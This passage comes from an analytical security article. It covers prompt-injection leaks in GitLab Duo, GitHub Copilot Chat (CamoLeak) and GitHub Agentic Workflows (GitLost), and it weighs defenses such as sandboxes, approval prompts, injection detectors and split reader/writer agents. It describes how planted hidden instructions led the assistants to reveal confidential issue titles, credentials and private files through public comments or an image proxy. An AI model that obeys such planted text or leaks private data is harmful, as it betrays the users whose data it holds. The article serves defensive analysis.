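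rogerace hid the instructions with wiki-link notation that displays a short label and conceals the rest. He had already reported this way of hiding text, but that report was closed as informative, which he considered fair because at the time it could only make part of a comment invisible. Once Duo read the comments, an attacker could use the same method to give it instructions that the project's members could not see. In April 2024, joaxcar had asked GitLab to prevent this, and GitLab had fixed his particular example eight months before rogerace's report about Duo.

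GitLab fixed the second flaw, CVE-2025-6945, on 12 November 2025, 164 days after the report. The flaw affected versions from 17.9 onwards, and GitLab rated its severity 3.5 out of 10. The release notes do not mention the earlier leak of internal comments. The low score fits the demonstration, which exposed an issue's title, although the title of an issue about an unpatched security flaw could tell an attacker where to look. The score would be too low if the same method could extract whole descriptions. rogerace did not test that, but GitLab's notice refers more broadly to "sensitive information from confidential issues". GitLab also scored the flaw as causing no loss of integrity, even though the attacker had dictated part of the review.

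By June 2025 GitLab.com almost certainly had duo-ui!52, the filter that stops Duo Chat from loading images from outside websites. The filter could not have prevented this leak, because the data never had to leave GitLab. Duo wrote the title in a comment, and the attacker refreshed the page to read it.

A more suitable barrier would limit what Duo can read before it writes in public. For example, GitLab could give the review feature only material that everyone with access to the merge request can already open. The reviews would then be less informed, because Duo would miss useful internal information, such as a warning that a change is malicious.

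### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison described the general pattern behind such leaks in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June 2025. He warned against combining three things in one AI system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that cause the system to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

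| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| joaxcar, March 2024 | A private issue | A comment on a public issue | A link the victim clicks |
| Mayraz, 2025 | Code in a private merge request | Source code in a public project | An image in Duo's answer |
| rogerace, 16 May 2025 | An internal comment | None needed | A public review |
| rogerace, 1 June 2025 | A confidential issue's title | An invisible comment | A public review |

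The leak of 16 May does not fit Willison's pattern, because it needed only two of the three elements. Willison was describing how an attacker steals data, but an assistant can also publish private text by mistake. If a company let Duo read only comments from its own staff, it would protect itself from planted instructions, but Duo could still repeat an internal comment in public.

The table also shows how broad the third element is. Willison calls the ways data can leave "almost limitless". In one of his examples, an attack on GitHub's official connector for AI agents published private data in a pull request, GitHub's name for a merge request. He names GitLab Duo among the recent cases and lists 14 earlier ones, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He writes that vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

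Their preference is understandable, because a company has little use for an assistant that cannot read its private code, and an assistant cannot review other people's contributions without reading them. Restricting images or links makes the assistant much less limited than that would. But each restriction blocks only one way of leaking data, and GitLab's filter did not block leaks through the public review.

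### GitLab's safeguards in 2026

GitLab has since built the Duo Agent Platform, a wider system whose agents can post comments, change files and run commands as well as answer questions. GitLab's documentation from mid-2026 describes several protections for the platform.

Some of GitLab's measures address the model directly. GitLab still puts labelled tags around untrusted text, and it instructs the feature that summarises discussions to warn users about suspicious comments without repeating them. That is a sensible response to joaxcar's reports if the model follows the instruction. For code review, GitLab mentions isolating the code, but that would not obviously cover instructions in a comment, which is where rogerace put his.

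A separate detector from the company HiddenLayer scans for prompt injections. The owner of a group can turn it off, have it record suspected attacks, or have it block them. On GitLab.com, it records without blocking by default. GitLab gives no reason for this choice, but blocking will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly in projects that contain security tests or discuss prompt injection. A record can help a company investigate a leak but not prevent one. Blocking would help more, but Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such products and considers even a 95 per cent detection rate a failing grade, since an attacker can keep rewording the instructions.

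GitLab also uses the idea of the lethal trifecta, but replaces Willison's third element, a way to send data out, with "autonomous action without approval". This covers harm that Willison's version leaves out, such as an agent deleting issues or flooding a project with comments. It also means that requiring human approval breaks the trifecta. In Willison's version, an agent that asks before posting still has a way to send data out, and its safety depends on whether the person notices what is in the post.

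#### Flows that run without approval

A flow is an automated task that one or more agents carry out on the machines GitLab uses to build and test code. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and outside addresses the agents can reach. A flow can read private data and write to GitLab only within a single top-level group. GitLab concludes that these limits break the trifecta.

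An example in the same guide shows why that is too optimistic. An attacker hides instructions in a merge request in a public project, and a developer assigns a code review agent to it. The agent runs as a flow, retrieves an access token from its environment and posts it as a public review comment. The sandbox blocks outside addresses, but this doesn't prevent the leak because the comment stays on GitLab. The agent needs no approval, so the example has all three elements of both GitLab's version and Willison's. The limit to one group reduces the damage, but many companies could have public and private projects in the same group.

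Agents that run commands also create risks beyond leaked text. GitLab fixed one such flaw, CVE-2026-18252, on 26 August 2026, according to Security NEXT's *GitLab、セキュリティアップデートで脆弱性7件を解消* (2026), a Japanese news report. The flaw let someone with a developer's role in a project run commands of their choice on the build system, because a Claude agent accepted configuration from a source that the developer controlled. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 7.3. Unlike the Duo attacks, which were open to strangers, this attack required a developer's role.

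#### Approval of writes

Chat agents on the GitLab website and agents in a developer's code editor do not run in this sandbox. Both ask the user before using a tool that writes to GitLab, and editor agents also ask before running a terminal command. GitLab says that without strict limits on these agents' tools, the full trifecta is present and security "relies primarily on human approval".

This gives the user a chance to stop a public comment that contains a password. But an agent can still fetch a private issue without asking, so the private text is already in the model's context by the time it proposes a comment. The user then has to recognise that text in the draft. A password might stand out, but a confidential title in a long review might not, especially to someone who sees such titles every day. Encoding the private text would make it even harder to recognise.

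Requiring approval for writes would not have stopped the 2025 attack on its own either, because Duo read a merge request and displayed an answer without writing anything to GitLab. The image filter remains the relevant protection against that attack.

GitLab could ask for the user's approval only when an agent working on a public project tries to open something private. Both joaxcar's and Mayraz's attacks involved such a step, and a user who had asked about a public file would have had good reason to refuse. Asking before every read would be impractical, because an agent may open dozens of files for one task and people would soon approve them without looking.

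#### Separate agents for reading and writing

GitLab also recommends splitting a task between two agents. In its example, a reader agent reads the merge request but cannot post anything. It passes an analysis to a writer agent, which can post a review but cannot read the merge request. The attacker's original text therefore never reaches the agent that can post, and the reader agent cannot carry out an instruction to delete or publish something.

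GitLab acknowledges that a planted instruction may leave the reader's analysis "degraded or broken". Even without an attack, the writer cannot check a doubtful point against the code.

The protection is also weaker than GitLab's diagram suggests, because the reader can still include private data in its analysis. In a case like rogerace's, the reader could follow the hidden comment, look up the confidential title and add it to the analysis. The writer would see nothing suspicious in its instructions and would publish the title as part of the review. Separate agents would stop this leak only if the reader also had no access to material that the review's audience could not see.

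GitLab suggests two ways to choose an agent's tools. A company can let the agent read widely but write only to the user's own computer, where the user can inspect the result before posting it. Or it can let the agent write widely but read only from a trusted set of files. Either choice gives stronger protection than an instruction to the model, but makes the agent less capable.

GitLab keeps changing these controls. Announcements listed with version 19.5 include new AI governance features and controls on the tools that outside AI systems can use through GitLab, so its defaults may have changed since mid-2026.

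### CamoLeak: a private issue sent out through GitHub's own image service

GitHub, GitLab's larger competitor, has had similar leaks. In June 2025 Legit Security found one in Copilot Chat, GitHub's counterpart to Duo Chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher hid instructions in a pull request's description using an invisible comment, which GitHub officially supports. Anyone who then asked Copilot about the pull request could receive an answer that the attacker controlled.

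Copilot, like Duo, had the permissions of the person using it. The researcher used them to extract the description of an unpatched vulnerability from an issue in a private project, a kind of theft that Legit Security had described only as a hypothetical danger in its account of Duo. He also had Copilot search the victim's whole codebase for a label commonly used for Amazon cloud credentials and send out what it found. The Duo attack had required the address of a particular merge request, but an attacker who can make the assistant search needs to know only what kind of secret to look for.

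The data leaked through images, as it had with Duo, even though GitHub restricted its pages to loading images from its own addresses. One of those addresses belongs to Camo, a service that fetches outside images on a reader's behalf, and the researcher found a way to use Camo's requests to carry private text to his own server. An approved list can therefore fail if even one service on it passes requests on to other websites.

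GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked the use of Camo to leak users' content. Turning off images is cruder than GitLab's filter but easier to get right, and a chat about code usually doesn't need them. But it does not affect links, and Legit Security had also shown Copilot putting private data into a link that the victim would have to click.

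### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

In July 2026, the AI security company Noma Security reported a leak that needed no image or link and didn't require a user to ask the AI anything. It concerned GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository (a store of code and its history). A team writes the agent's task in ordinary language. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

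Noma opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a sales executive. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, fetched the README files (introductory pages) from a public repository and a private one, and posted them in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but they failed.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that Noma attacked its own repositories and the agent exposed one private README. The name GitLost and the headlines about leaked private repositories overstate what the test showed. However, the workflow could also read other private files, and the method did not depend on the file being a README.

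Responsibility is harder to assign. Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights describes the workflow as misconfigured. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner supplies an access token that covers them. The owner must therefore have given access to private code to an agent that takes requests from the public. That was a mistake, but an easy one to make, because GitHub supports workflows that read several repositories.

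Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that a misled agent could place secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The first protection it described was to isolate the agent and restrict its internet access. But as with GitLab's flows, that does not stop an agent from leaking data in a comment it has permission to post.

GitLost had no software fix when Noma published it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma had instead proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reported that Noma's advice to companies included giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly.

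GitHub moved Agentic Workflows out of public testing on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). By default, the agent can only read, and separate jobs do any writing. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs. Using a separate writing job also has limited value when the workflow is meant to answer public issues, because that job must be able to post public comments.

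GitHub can also filter the untrusted content itself. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. If a team sets the minimum level to "approved", the agent sees contributions from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, but not an issue from a stranger. This would stop an outsider from repeating Noma's attack, however persuasive the wording. It would also make the agent useless for sorting bug reports from the public, so a team that needs an agent for that job would do better to deny it access to private repositories.
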